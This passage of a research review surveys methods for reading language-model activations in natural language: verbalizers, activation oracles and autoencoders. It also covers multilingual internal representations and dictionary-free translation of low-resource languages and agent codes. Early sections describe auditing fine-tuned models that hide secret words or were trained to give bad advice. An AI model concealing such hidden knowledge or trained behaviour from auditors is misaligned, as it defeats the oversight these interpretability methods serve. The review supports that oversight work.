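Training on differences can improve the results. The researchers gave the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B an extra reward for naming the secret words of six copies, then tested it on seven others. Mentions of the correct word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. If the NLA had only learned to write common nouns more often, mentions of the wrong words should have risen too. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

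Broader changes in behaviour are harder to recover. On three models trained to give bad advice, an auditing agent that read NLA descriptions of the differences scored 2.67 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.18 with an oracle and 3.55 with an older method that combines patching and steering. An agent that could only send prompts to the two models scored 1.80. This suggests that the activations provided information beyond the models' visible behaviour, though that agent was limited to five prompts and a real auditor could send thousands.

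### Knowledge that a model can use but not state

A source may also contain information that it can't report when asked. Teenagers tend to choose different words from pensioners, so a model that predicts words well may infer a writer's age. But fine-tuning it as an assistant gives it little practice at stating that age.

Bazzani and Mossing built three tests of this kind of *latent knowledge*. They used blog posts by writers in three age groups, extracts from books of three historical periods, and English essays by people with nine native languages. They removed any document that revealed the answer. Qwen3-8B had to name the age group, period or native language, working either from the document or from NLA descriptions of its own activations on that document. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the documents for almost every wording.

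The verbalizer passed this input-only control. Its descriptions gave privileged information in the sense that asking Qwen about the text did not bring it out. But the information was in the text, and a better reader could find it. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone than Qwen did with the descriptions.

The comparison also gave the descriptions some advantages. Qwen received eight descriptions of each of four to eight activations, so it had 64 descriptions to draw on for a blog post. The verbalizer had also learned to write from summaries of the training texts by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It may have learned from Sonnet how to spot an old book or a non-native writer, then applied that skill to text recovered from the activations. A useful control would be to train another copy of Qwen to write Sonnet's summaries directly from the text. If this copy's descriptions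 helped just as much, the activations would not explain the gain.

But Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment on predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's answer, in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, did no better than a predictor that had only the transcript. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

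### Reading another model

Using an interpreter from a different family could help expose answers that come from the interpreter's own knowledge, but such an interpreter may read the source poorly. When Ministral read Llama3's activations, it answered few of Li and colleagues' factual questions. For example, it gave Japan as the country of origin for the activations from the text about paella. It did fairly well on questions like those in its training, such as how an assistant would express itself.

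*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) shows that more thorough training can help. It trains an *adapter*, a small network that turns one model's activation into a series of inputs that another model can read. The adapter first learns to help the interpreter write out the source's text, and then both learn from about 950,000 questions and answers. After this training, Qwen3-4B interpreted Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as Llama interpreted its own. Qwen's answers scored 0.37 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers, and Llama's scored 0.38. The method also worked with sources from the Gemma and Yi families.

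When the researchers removed the activations, the fine-tuned interpreter still did fairly well on classification questions, which shows how much it had learned from the questions themselves. It did much worse on specific facts and summaries, so the activations were contributing information. However, the questions were about input texts of at most 64 tokens, and none of the controls gave the interpreter those texts. The results show that an interpreter from one model family can recover the input to a model from another, but they don't establish that it can report what that model has learned.

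### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself. They trained several interpreters to describe what kinds of text activate particular directions inside Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the descriptions out of 100 for agreement with reference labels. Whole activations have no reference labels, so they scored those descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real activity, multiplied by 100.

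| Interpreter | Learned directions | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a map learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The map converts the source's activations into the interpreter's format. Li, Guo and colleagues take the results as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. The results seem better described as access to a similar format, since the close relative did as well as the source and a better map made the larger model far more accurate. Sharing a format also reduces the training needed. With under 1% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%.

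Another of their tests shows that an interpreter can be right about the source without reading it. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its original version would answer a multiple-choice question if a hint such as "Hint: A" were removed. It was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. Neither model received any activations. Qwen probably did better because the same questions are hard for it and its original version, so it could predict when a hint would matter.

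Correct predictions that come from the interpreter's own knowledge depend on the two models having the same knowledge and habits. This matters even to an auditor who doesn't care where a correct prediction comes from, because auditors are often looking for something that fine-tuning has added to one of the models. In the shuffled test, the interpreter's assumptions about Mohammad Aziz were wrong because the source had learned something unusual.

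### What separates successes from failures

These results depend more on whether the answer could be guessed than on anything else. Verbalizers scored well on currencies and on people whose attributes fitted their names, but a model that recovered the text and guessed would also have scored well. When the attributes were shuffled, Li and colleagues' trained verbalizer averaged only 3.5% across the six questions. Although the verbalizers often missed the word in the Taboo tests, those results are more convincing than the high scores on currencies because the shared text gave no clue to the word.

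Shared weights matter because they keep the source's activations readable to the interpreter. A lightly fine-tuned copy holds different information from its original but encodes it in much the same way. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* found that the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reconstructed activations from the model's Taboo copies slightly better than activations from the original. The same NLA failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Reconstruction was also less accurate for all the Taboo copies of Llama-3.3-70B than for the original, especially on prompts about the game.

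Training on more varied data also helped the oracles here, as it did on other tests, at least for the open models. Their 14% can't be compared directly with the 3.5% above, because the people and most of the models were different.

The evidence on whether larger interpreters do better is mixed. Claude Haiku 3.5 did best on shuffled attributes, but Anthropic trained its oracle differently, and the choice of training data didn't clearly affect its score. A larger interpreter can also do worse, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama did when describing a smaller Llama model. Size also adds a risk, because a model with more knowledge can better guess an answer without reading it from the source.

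The source's current task may also matter. A Taboo model needs its secret word to give hints, but a model that has just read "My name is" does not need a favourite drink to continue the text. Nobody has tested this directly by asking about the same fact both when the source needs it and when it doesn't. Position certainly matters, since in Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions of the Taboo models mentioned the secret word far more often when taken from the start of the model's reply than from anywhere else.

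### Controls for a convincing study

A study should first show that the activations the verbalizer receives contain the fact. Either a probe should recover the fact from those same activations, or the source should use it in its next words. Showing that the source can state the fact in answer to some other prompt isn't enough.

The input-only control should have every advantage the verbalizer has, including practice at answering in the same style, the same number of attempts and the same length limit. It should also include a stronger model. If Claude can get the answer from the text and Qwen cannot, the verbalizer may still be useful for studying Qwen, but an auditor with access to Claude doesn't need it. A separate control should try to get the answer by prompting the source, because information is not privileged if a few well-chosen questions can reveal it.

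Researchers should also test the interpreter with no activations and with activations from the wrong source. The most informative version of this test gives several fine-tuned copies the same text and counts how often each possible answer appears for each copy. The counts show which answers the interpreter tends to give regardless of the source, as well as how often it is correct.

Tests should use facts on which the source and the interpreter differ. Li and colleagues suggest questions that the two models answer differently from the same text, or events recent enough that only one of them was trained on them. If the interpreter switches from its own answer to the source's when it receives the source's activations, it is probably not guessing. It is just as important to test that the interpreter does not attribute to the source information that only the interpreter has.

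The wording of the question can also supply the answer, so it needs a separate check. When Li and colleagues asked about a New Zealand coin and added that the currency "must be" the shekel, their verbalizer answered that it was. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes having the verbalizer describe the activation without being given any question, and having another model answer from that description. A reader can then check whether the answer was in the description, though the verbalizer could still have put its own knowledge there.

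Comparing two interpreters is more informative when they disagree, because they may agree only as a result of shared assumptions. When Denamganaï gave an oracle and an NLA the same activation, their answers had only a minority of concepts in common. At least some of that difference must come from the interpreters, since the activation was the same.

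## Does it matter which human languages the interpreter learned?

An interpreter's languages affect its translations, as does its knowledge. English speakers can say "brother" without specifying whether he is older or younger, but Chinese speakers usually choose between *gēge*, an older brother, and *dìdi*, a younger one. A translation into Chinese may therefore add a relative age that the source doesn't represent, and a translation into English may omit one that the source does represent.

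Ideally, an interpreter trained on many languages would form concepts that aren't specific to any one of them. But it might work in English internally whatever language it writes in, so that its Chinese or Finnish output only rewords an English interpretation. Researchers have looked for both patterns in ordinary multilingual models.

### English words in the middle layers

In its last step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Each token has its own list of weights for computing its score, as in a probe. The *logit lens* applies this last step to an activation from an earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

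Suppose the activation at a middle layer is (0.8, −0.3, 0.5), and the weights are (2, 0, 1) for "water" and (1, 1, 1) for the French "eau". "Water" scores 2.1 and "eau" scores 1.0, so "water" is about three times (e^1.1) as probable as "eau". If later layers change the activation to (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), the scores become 1.0 and 1.7, and the model writes "eau".

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) reports this pattern in Llama-3.1-70B. When the model continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French words. Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" did not appear in English first. The researchers also had four models write 720 sentences each and measured the share of words whose English equivalents appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, the share was 71% in Gemma-2-27B but 41% in Aya-23-35B,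 which learned from 23 languages.

The lens can only return tokens, however, so even a concept that belongs to no language will appear as a word in one. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a lens to a model given English recordings and English prompts. The idea of music appeared in five languages at once. The top word was English in 52.6% of readings and Chinese in 38.5%, and the language of the input can't explain the Chinese words.

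The amount of English found also depends on the method used to read the activations. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with two alternatives on the same activations. A *tuned lens* first converts the activation into a prediction of the final layer's activation. The other method ignores words and compares the activation with each language's typical activations to find the closest match. Both alternatives found less English than the logit lens and more of the languages in the task.

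Neither alternative is clearly better. The tuned lens may show the language the model is about to output instead of the one it is using at that layer. The method based on resemblance learns from activations sorted by input language, so it may detect the language of the input. Bayazit and colleagues say they can't tell which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly.

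### Steering and shared concepts

Steering gives more direct evidence because it changes what the model writes. Schut and colleagues made topic vectors by subtracting activations for one kind of text from activations for another, for example "hate" from "love". They did this for 72 target words in five languages, then added each vector to the model's activations as it wrote. They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Vectors made from English text generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the language the model was writing in.

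Schut and colleagues' result is good evidence that English has a privileged position in the model, but weaker evidence that the model's concepts are themselves English. They argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the concepts are universal. But a model trained on far more English may represent English sentences more accurately, which would give cleaner vectors even if all its languages used the same concepts. Their vectors for one topic also pointed in fairly similar directions across languages.

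Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Multilinguality* that language models represent different languages in a shared space. They asked two models the same factual questions in several languages and compared the activations. Similarity in direction, where 1 means identical, peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers, even for pairs as different as English and Arabic. Similar wording could have explained this, so they also compared questions about different facts, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain. At the layers where the models retrieved the answer, similarity fell for different facts but stayed high for the same fact.

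The logit lens showed mostly English in the middle layers of LLaMA2, whose training text was 89.7% English. In BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English, it showed a mixture of languages that included French, Spanish and German. So two models can each have a space shared across languages but differ in how much English the lens shows there, depending on their training text.

Qian and Scherrer's *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) helps reconcile the two views. They took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied one activation from the successful run into the failing one. As a control, they copied an activation from a successful translation of a different sentence.

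In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, copying in an activation at layers 15 and 16 could switch the output to English, whether the activation came from the same question or a different one. The content of the sentence made no difference until layer 17. On multiple-choice questions, copying the activation for the same question raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17, while an activation for a different question left it near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular language other than English took effect only at about layer 24. Two other models showed the same order.

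The signal for English therefore came before the content and did not depend on it. Finding that signal in a middle layer does not show that the model has put the content into English, because the signal and the content can be separate parts of one activation.

### What a second language does to English

A shared space could still depend on which languages the model was trained on. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 small models of 310 million parameters each, all with the same design, tokenizer and training recipe. They compared models trained on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, French and Persian, with models trained only on English.

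Two separately trained models have no common format, so the researchers rotated one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white to red. A concept's position is the distance it lies along the direction from one end of the contrast to the other. The disagreement D between two models is the average difference between their positions for the same concepts. Even two English-only models disagree if they start from different random numbers, so the measure of interest is

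excess = D(English-only, bilingual) − D(English-only, another English-only)

Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of "wedding dress", which a bilingual model might place differently between white and red because Chinese brides traditionally wore red. They offer it as an illustration and did not measure it. Using invented positions, suppose an English-only model places the dress 3.0 units towards white and an English–Chinese model places it only 0.6 units towards white. If two English-only models typically differ by 2.26, this difference of 2.4 is 0.14 larger than usual.

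| Matched between the models | English documents | Disagreement between English-only models | Median excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 2.26 | 0.16 |
| Amount of English | Different | 2.26 | 0.18 |
| Total training | Same | 3.20 | 0.53 |
| Total training | Different | 3.20 | 0.32 |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was only about 7% to 17% of the disagreement that random starting numbers alone produce. A control set of physical words, including parts of the body, moved at least as much as words about food, family or religion, so the excess was not specifically cultural.

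The cause is less certain than the effect. The bilingual model trained either on as much English as the English-only model but for twice as long, or for the same time but on half as much English. No comparison can match both training time and the amount of English, because the second language has to take up some of the training. Training a model on English plus material in no human language, such as computer code, would help to separate the effect of a second language from the effects of longer training or less English.

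Mukherjee and colleagues also report that different second languages can shift the same concept in opposite directions. However, they trained only one model for each bilingual condition, so any single shift could easily come from that model's random initialization. They did not test whether any of these shifts changed what the models wrote.

An interpreter's other languages may therefore affect its English translations. An interpreter trained on English and Chinese could describe a whale call differently from one trained on English and Finnish, even if both wrote in English. The evidence so far makes this plausible, but the effect would probably be small compared with the ordinary variation between interpreters.

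### Why agreement between languages may prove little

When readings of an unfamiliar source in several languages agree, each additional reading adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the others. Suppose a reading mentions danger 80% of the time when the source's state represents danger and 20% of the time when it doesn't. One reading that mentions danger multiplies the odds that danger is represented by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and three independent ones multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Starting from a 10% chance, the three independent readings raise it to 88%. If the second and third only repeat the first in other words, the chance rises to 31%.

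Three readings from one interpreter are probably closer to the second case. If the interpreter works like the models that Qian and Scherrer studied, it determines most of the content before the language, so a mistake in the content would appear in all three languages. The interpreter was also trained on a single corpus, so a false association it learned from English text can appear in its Chinese and Finnish output.

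Agreement among answers can still be informative, even when they are all in the same language. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* found that agreement among twenty answers from one oracle gave the best-calibrated confidence of the methods it tested for free-text answers. The question is therefore whether changing the language adds anything to asking again in English.

### A test in English, Chinese and Finnish

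Suppose a source model has just read "Robin's brother arrived", and an interpreter describes the same activation in English, Chinese and Finnish. The English description is "her brother has arrived", and the Chinese one means "her older brother has arrived". The Finnish one uses *hän*, a pronoun that means either "he" or "she".

| Claim | English | Chinese | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A brother has arrived | Stated | Stated | Stated |
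| Robin is female | Stated | Stated | Not stated |
| The brother is older | Not stated | Stated | Not stated |

All three readings mention a brother, so that claim does not depend on the grammar or vocabulary of one language. It could still come from an assumption the interpreter makes in every language. The agreement about Robin's sex is weaker evidence, because English and written Chinese both usually require a choice between "his" and "her". The Finnish reading doesn't contradict them, since the Finnish pronoun doesn't indicate sex.

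To test whether "older brother" came from the activation, the researchers could read activations from two more texts, one about an older brother and one about a younger brother. If the Chinese reading changes from *gēge* to *dìdi*, the activation carries information about age that the other readings left out. If it is *gēge* both times, the Chinese vocabulary probably led the interpreter to supply an age.

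An outright contradiction, such as a Finnish reading that mentions a sister, would be harder to interpret. The interpreter may have learned too little Finnish, or it may have the right content and fail to put it into words. In an example from Wang and colleagues, LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for Canada's capital and reached "Ottawa" in its middle layers, but answered "Toronto" in Chinese. A limit on tokens could also leave less room for detail in one language than in another. Researchers should check each language on activations with known content and repeat each reading to learn how often the interpreter contradicts itself.

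The most important comparison is between one reading in each of three languages and three readings in English. If the extra languages add evidence, then on activations with known content, claims that appear in all three languages should be true more often than claims that appear in all three English readings. The wrong-source control from the previous section would also show how often the languages agree for reasons unrelated to the source.

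Each reading must start from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated a finished description into French to look for a private code, but this gives only one reading in two languages. A stronger test would use three interpreters trained on separate corpora, though they would still share errors if one model wrote all their training answers. Even then, humans would have written all the corpora, so agreement between the interpreters could not rule out an assumption that English, Chinese and Finnish speakers share.

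Agreement between readings also would not show that the source system uses what they describe. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, searched the model Gemma 2 for directions that were active when it began to translate. They found 22 that recurred across four combinations of source, target and prompt language. Only one consistently improved translation when they strengthened it and generally worsened translation when they removed it. In Gemma 3, they again found that only one of 22 recurring directions had these effects.

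No published study appears to have translated one internal state into several languages and compared the results. In the closest study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) kept the labels in English and changed the language of the source's input. Karne chose directions in Gemma-3-27B that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described the sentence's content. Karne then tested whether those directions were also active for the same sentence in other forms.

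At layer 53, the chosen directions were inactive for 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The directions were chosen because they worked in English and Russian. This favoured those languages, but it can't explain the gap between the two Serbian alphabets, which spell the same words. Karne used labels from Claude Sonnet, and labels from Gemini Flash Lite led to almost the same gap. The two models' labels often agreed, as with "diseases and conditions" for one direction, but neither label showed that the direction could be inactive for Serbian text on that subject.

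## Can an unknown code be translated without a dictionary?

An interpreter that starts as a copy of its source can use the same weights to read the source's representations. It doesn't have this advantage with a code that agents invented or with animal calls, and nobody can supply a dictionary for either. A human language that the model has hardly seen is an easier starting point, because its speakers live in the same world as the reader and a linguist has already written down what many of its sentences mean.

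### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts, so language models learn almost nothing about it in training. The benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book* provides material about the language in the prompt. According to *Cartridges* (2025), this material is a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. The model then translates new sentences without changing its weights. Researchers score each translation from 0 to 100, mainly by how many short runs of characters it shares with a reference translation.

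The 500-page grammar book contains grammatical explanations and more than 1,000 translated example sentences. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested the explanations and the examples separately with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Material in the prompt | Score into Kalamang | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
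| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book, but they worked as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation from English, the whole book worked slightly better. Aycock and colleagues attribute this advantage to vocabulary, because across all their prompts the score rose with the share of the test words that appeared in the prompt. The explanations may have helped mainly through the words they contain.

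Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) got a similar result from a small model, Qwen3-4B, in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. They trained it on other languages to use dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages, then tested it on Kalamang. It scored 38.4 when translating into English with all three. Removing the grammar passages lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while removing the dictionary lowered it by 7.0 and removing the examples by 9.1.

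Language models can use a grammar, however, when it is small and the sentences are short. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages and gave GPT-5 the complete rules connecting them. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second. Under those conditions, GPT-5 was almost always exactly right, but its accuracy fell sharply as the grammar approached the several thousand rules needed to model a human language. The models' most common errors were using the wrong word, making one up or leaving one untranslated.

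These invented grammars also gave an exact equivalent for every word, which a linguist's description of a real language does not. Real grammars are also harder to use because models have trouble finding the rule that applies to a given sentence, according to earlier work cited in *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026).

Larger models do much better on Kalamang. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book*, Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4.1 scored 17.4 with no material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both. They report a score of 57.0 for a linguist who learned from the same kind of material. Aycock and colleagues consider the human score a flawed benchmark because the linguist may have learned from the test sentences. Nobody seems to have published Kalamang scores for the far stronger models of late 2026.

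Overlap scores can mislead in both directions. Petty and colleagues could check their translations exactly, and they found that overlap measures strongly overstated accuracy. Shaw and colleagues worried that a low score could hide an acceptable translation with unusual wording, so they asked people to judge translations into Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in Central Africa. Native speakers put GPT-4.1's translations back into English, and a judge compared the results with those from a native translator. On general sentences, the judge preferred the model's version about 14% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both were equally accurate. The figure for a linguist with a grammar and dictionary was 13%. One sentence that advised keeping away from a person who is shouting in public came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always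 be informed."

### Matching what a listener would believe

Nobody has written a grammar of the agents' code, but researchers can watch the agents use it. Andreas and colleagues treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. To match messages this way, they need to know how often the agents send each message in each situation, and how often human players use each phrase in the same situations.

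Let s be the speaker's situation and c what the listener can already see. After a message z, a listener who knows how speakers use it should believe in s with probability

β(s | z, c) = p(z | s) p(s | c) / Σ p(z | s′) p(s′ | c)

The sum in the denominator covers every situation s′ the speaker might be in. The mismatch between an agent's message z and a human phrase z′ is then

q(z, z′) = average over c of Σ β(s | z, c) × log[β(s | z, c) / β(s | z′, c)]

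The average gives most weight to the circumstances in which both messages are likely. The mismatch is 0 if the two messages always produce the same beliefs. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest mismatch.

Suppose a speaker has to indicate one of two brown birds, each equally likely to be the target. The table gives invented probabilities that a speaker would use each message for each bird.

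| Message | Small bird | Large bird |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' message m | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "Small" | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| "Brown" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A listener who receives m should believe that the target is the small bird with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. "Small" leads to the same probability, 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so its mismatch is 0. "Brown" leads to a probability of 0.5, so its mismatch is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13. The method therefore translates m as "small".

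A more conventional method would translate m as the phrase that people use most often in the situations where agents send m. People say "brown" in 40% of those situations and "small" in 25%, so this method would translate m as "brown", which gives the listener no information.

Andreas and colleagues prove that a translation with a small mismatch also can't do much damage to the game. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most D, a listener who acts rationally on the translation earns on average at least

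(reward with a shared language) − √(2D)

For "brown", D is 0.13, so the loss can be at most about 0.51. A listener who understood m would pick the small bird and be right 75% of the time. A listener who heard "brown" would have no reason to prefer either bird and might always pick the large one, which is right 25% of the time. That loss of 0.50 is just under the limit. To keep the loss below 0.1, the mismatch D has to be below 0.005. The proof covers simple games in which one player sends a single message and the other takes a single action.

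Translation worked less well in the driving game, in which two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. A simulated human listener read a translated message and guessed which of two situations the agent had been in. It was right 57% of the time with belief matching, 50% with random translations and 45% with the conventional method. Agents reading each other's untranslated messages were right 85% of the time, so the translations lost most of what the messages conveyed. Driving success is an even weaker test of translation quality. When agents received translated human messages, 67% of games ended successfully with belief matching, compared with 64% with random translations.

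The method also depends on access that researchers rarely have. They can run trained agents in as many situations as they like and record every message, but they can't do this with a whale or list the situations it distinguishes.

### Translation from plausibility alone

In *unsupervised translation*, a computer learns to translate between two languages, such as English and French, from separate collections of text in each, without any paired translations. This can sometimes work because English and French texts cover much the same subjects. A common technique turns both collections into embeddings and looks for a simple transformation, such as a rotation, that aligns the two sets.

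Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a theory for sources whose subjects differ from those of English texts. They replace the English collection with a prior ρ, which gives a probability to any English text as a translation from this source. A language model could provide it, after a prompt that describes the source's world. They then consider a set of possible translators f and choose the one whose translations of the source texts x₁ to xₘ have the highest total

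log ρ(f(x₁)) + … + log ρ(f(xₘ))

Their small example has three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones: "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (shrimp-like animals). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably corresponds to "eat". There are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to match the other three Welsh words to the four English animals.

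Only one of the 24 translators turns every Welsh sentence into one of the English ones. "Siarc" has to be the shark because, in the English sentences, only sharks eat their own kind, which makes "eog" the salmon and "bennog" the herring. The prior allows unfamiliar sentences, but in this example it makes each of them five times less probable than a familiar one. Swapping the salmon and the herring produces two unfamiliar sentences, "herring eat salmon" and "sharks eat herring", so that translator scores 25 times lower. Sharks do eat herring, but the prior is based only on the English sentences, and that isn't one of them.

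The method works only if wrong translators eventually produce implausible text. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a text about someone who has just come back from the reef, where there were a lot of sea turtles. A wrong translator might render the first mention of the reef as "the ocean basin", which is just as plausible on its own. But when the text goes on to mention the turtles at the reef, GPT-3 gives the wrong version a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, compared with 10⁻²² for the right one. Using "basin" both times removes the inconsistency, but the probability is still only 10⁻²⁵, presumably because sea turtles don't live in the deep ocean. Such errors should add up over thousands of texts.

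### How much text would be enough?

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed two deliberately simple models of language to find out how much source text is needed to translate without a dictionary. In the *common nonsense* model, they assumed nothing about grammar, only that a share α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages. An example is "I died 3 times tomorrow".

A rough calculation shows how nonsense exposes a wrong translator. Suppose the translator gets a share ε of the texts wrong, and each wrong translation has a chance α of being nonsense. It gets through m texts without producing any nonsense with probability (1 − α)^(εm), or roughly e^(−αεm). With N possible translators, about N × e^(−αεm) bad ones could survive. This number falls below 1 when ε is greater than

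log N / (αm)

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this bound on error, apart from a constant. With a million possible translators, α = 0.1 and 10,000 texts, it comes to about 1.4%. They also show that for some sets of translators no method could do much better.

The number of texts needed depends heavily on N. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a translation model with 5 billion parameters. If each parameter could take just two values, N would be 2 to the power of 5 billion, and an error of 10% would require about 350 billion texts at the same α, while Sharma and colleagues had 8,719 codas. Any whale translator learned this way would have to come from a much narrower set, perhaps a word list with a few rules for combining the words. Repeated messages don't help, because in the full bound m can't exceed the number of different texts in the source language.

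Their other model treats a language as a network of facts, like the one about which animals eat which. With r nouns in the source language, n in English and d relations per English noun, the error is at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

In this model, α is the agreement between the two languages about the facts. More recordings can't reduce the term before the plus sign, which the first section discussed. They reduce the term after it, but slowly, since halving that term takes four times as many recordings.

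In both models, complex languages are easier to translate because, although they have more words to get wrong, they also have more facts to check the words against. With ten nouns on each side, identifying the correct matching takes about 22 bits of information, and there are 100 ordered pairs of nouns that might be related. With 20 nouns, it takes 61 bits, less than three times as much, while the number of pairs quadruples to 400. In simulations, Goldwasser and colleagues translated more accurately when the source language had more nouns.

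This is a reason for some optimism about whales, if their communication really is complex in this sense. The results also cover only what could be learned from the data in principle. Finding the best translator might take an impractical amount of computing, and the proofs assume that the right translator is among the candidates. Even then, several word mappings may fit the same evidence, as a later section discusses.

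### Translating the codes of image-guessing agents

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents' codes can be translated without a dictionary. They trained pairs of agents on a guessing game with photographs. One agent sees a picture and sends a message of six symbols from a set of 64, and the other has to pick the picture out of ten. They then gave a translation system the agents' messages and a collection of English captions, without indicating which caption went with which message.

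They wrote that earlier methods, including that of Andreas and colleagues, relied on parallel data, but Andreas and colleagues say they had none. The two groups disagree about what counts as parallel data. Belief matching uses no paired messages, but it requires information about the situation behind each message, and this system never receives the pictures.

Levy and colleagues made four versions of the game by changing the nine wrong pictures. If the target was a giraffe, the wrong pictures could be random, one from each of nine other categories, other animals, or other giraffes. They compared each translation with the picture's five captions and kept the best match, scored with BLEU, which measures shared sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. They also used CLIP, an image-and-text model, to score how well each translation fitted the picture.

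| Wrong pictures in the game | Correct guesses | Variety of messages (entropy) | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.2% | 7.8 | 6.9 | 0.183 |
| Nine other categories | 78.4% | 7.7 | 9.2 | 0.191 |
| Same broad group | 77.4% | 9.3 | 6.1 | 0.176 |
| Same category | 70.5% | 6.8 | 7.4 | 0.180 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 14.3 | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The translations often named the main subject of the picture but missed the details. Human captions score 0.29 on CLIP, so the best translations closed about 30% of the gap between the untrained agents' level and human captions. The same system scored only 5.7 on BLEU when translating Chinese captions into English, though it had far fewer Chinese captions to learn from.

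The untrained agents are a weak comparison, because their score of 0.07 suggests that their "translations" hardly resembled captions. A normal caption for the wrong photograph would probably score higher, since many captions share phrases such as "a man standing in". A better control would pair each picture with the translation of a message about a different picture.

Levy and colleagues conclude that a varied world makes agents' codes easier to translate, but variety can't be the whole explanation. The game with random pictures was just as varied as the game with nine other categories, yet its code was harder to translate than the code from the game with only giraffes. The game with nine other categories produced the best scores, probably because it rewarded messages that name the kind of thing in the picture, as captions do.

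The game with other animals led to the most varied messages of the four and the worst translations. This doesn't contradict the theory that complex languages are easier to translate, because in that theory, complexity means how many relations connect the things a language describes, not how unpredictable its messages are. The untrained agents' messages, for example, were the least predictable of all but meant nothing.

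These agents also had more in common with English speakers than you might expect from their invented symbols. Both agents processed the photographs with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that people had sorted into categories, and the captions described the same photographs as the messages. Still, each pair of agents developed its own code. Different examples translated well from each pair's code, so researchers would have to train a new translator for every pair.

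### When the true message sounds unlikely

All these methods work best when the source's messages are about things people also talk about. Belief matching picks from phrases that human players used, so it returns the closest phrase even if the agents are signalling something no player mentioned. The photograph experiment avoided this problem because the messages and captions had the same subjects.

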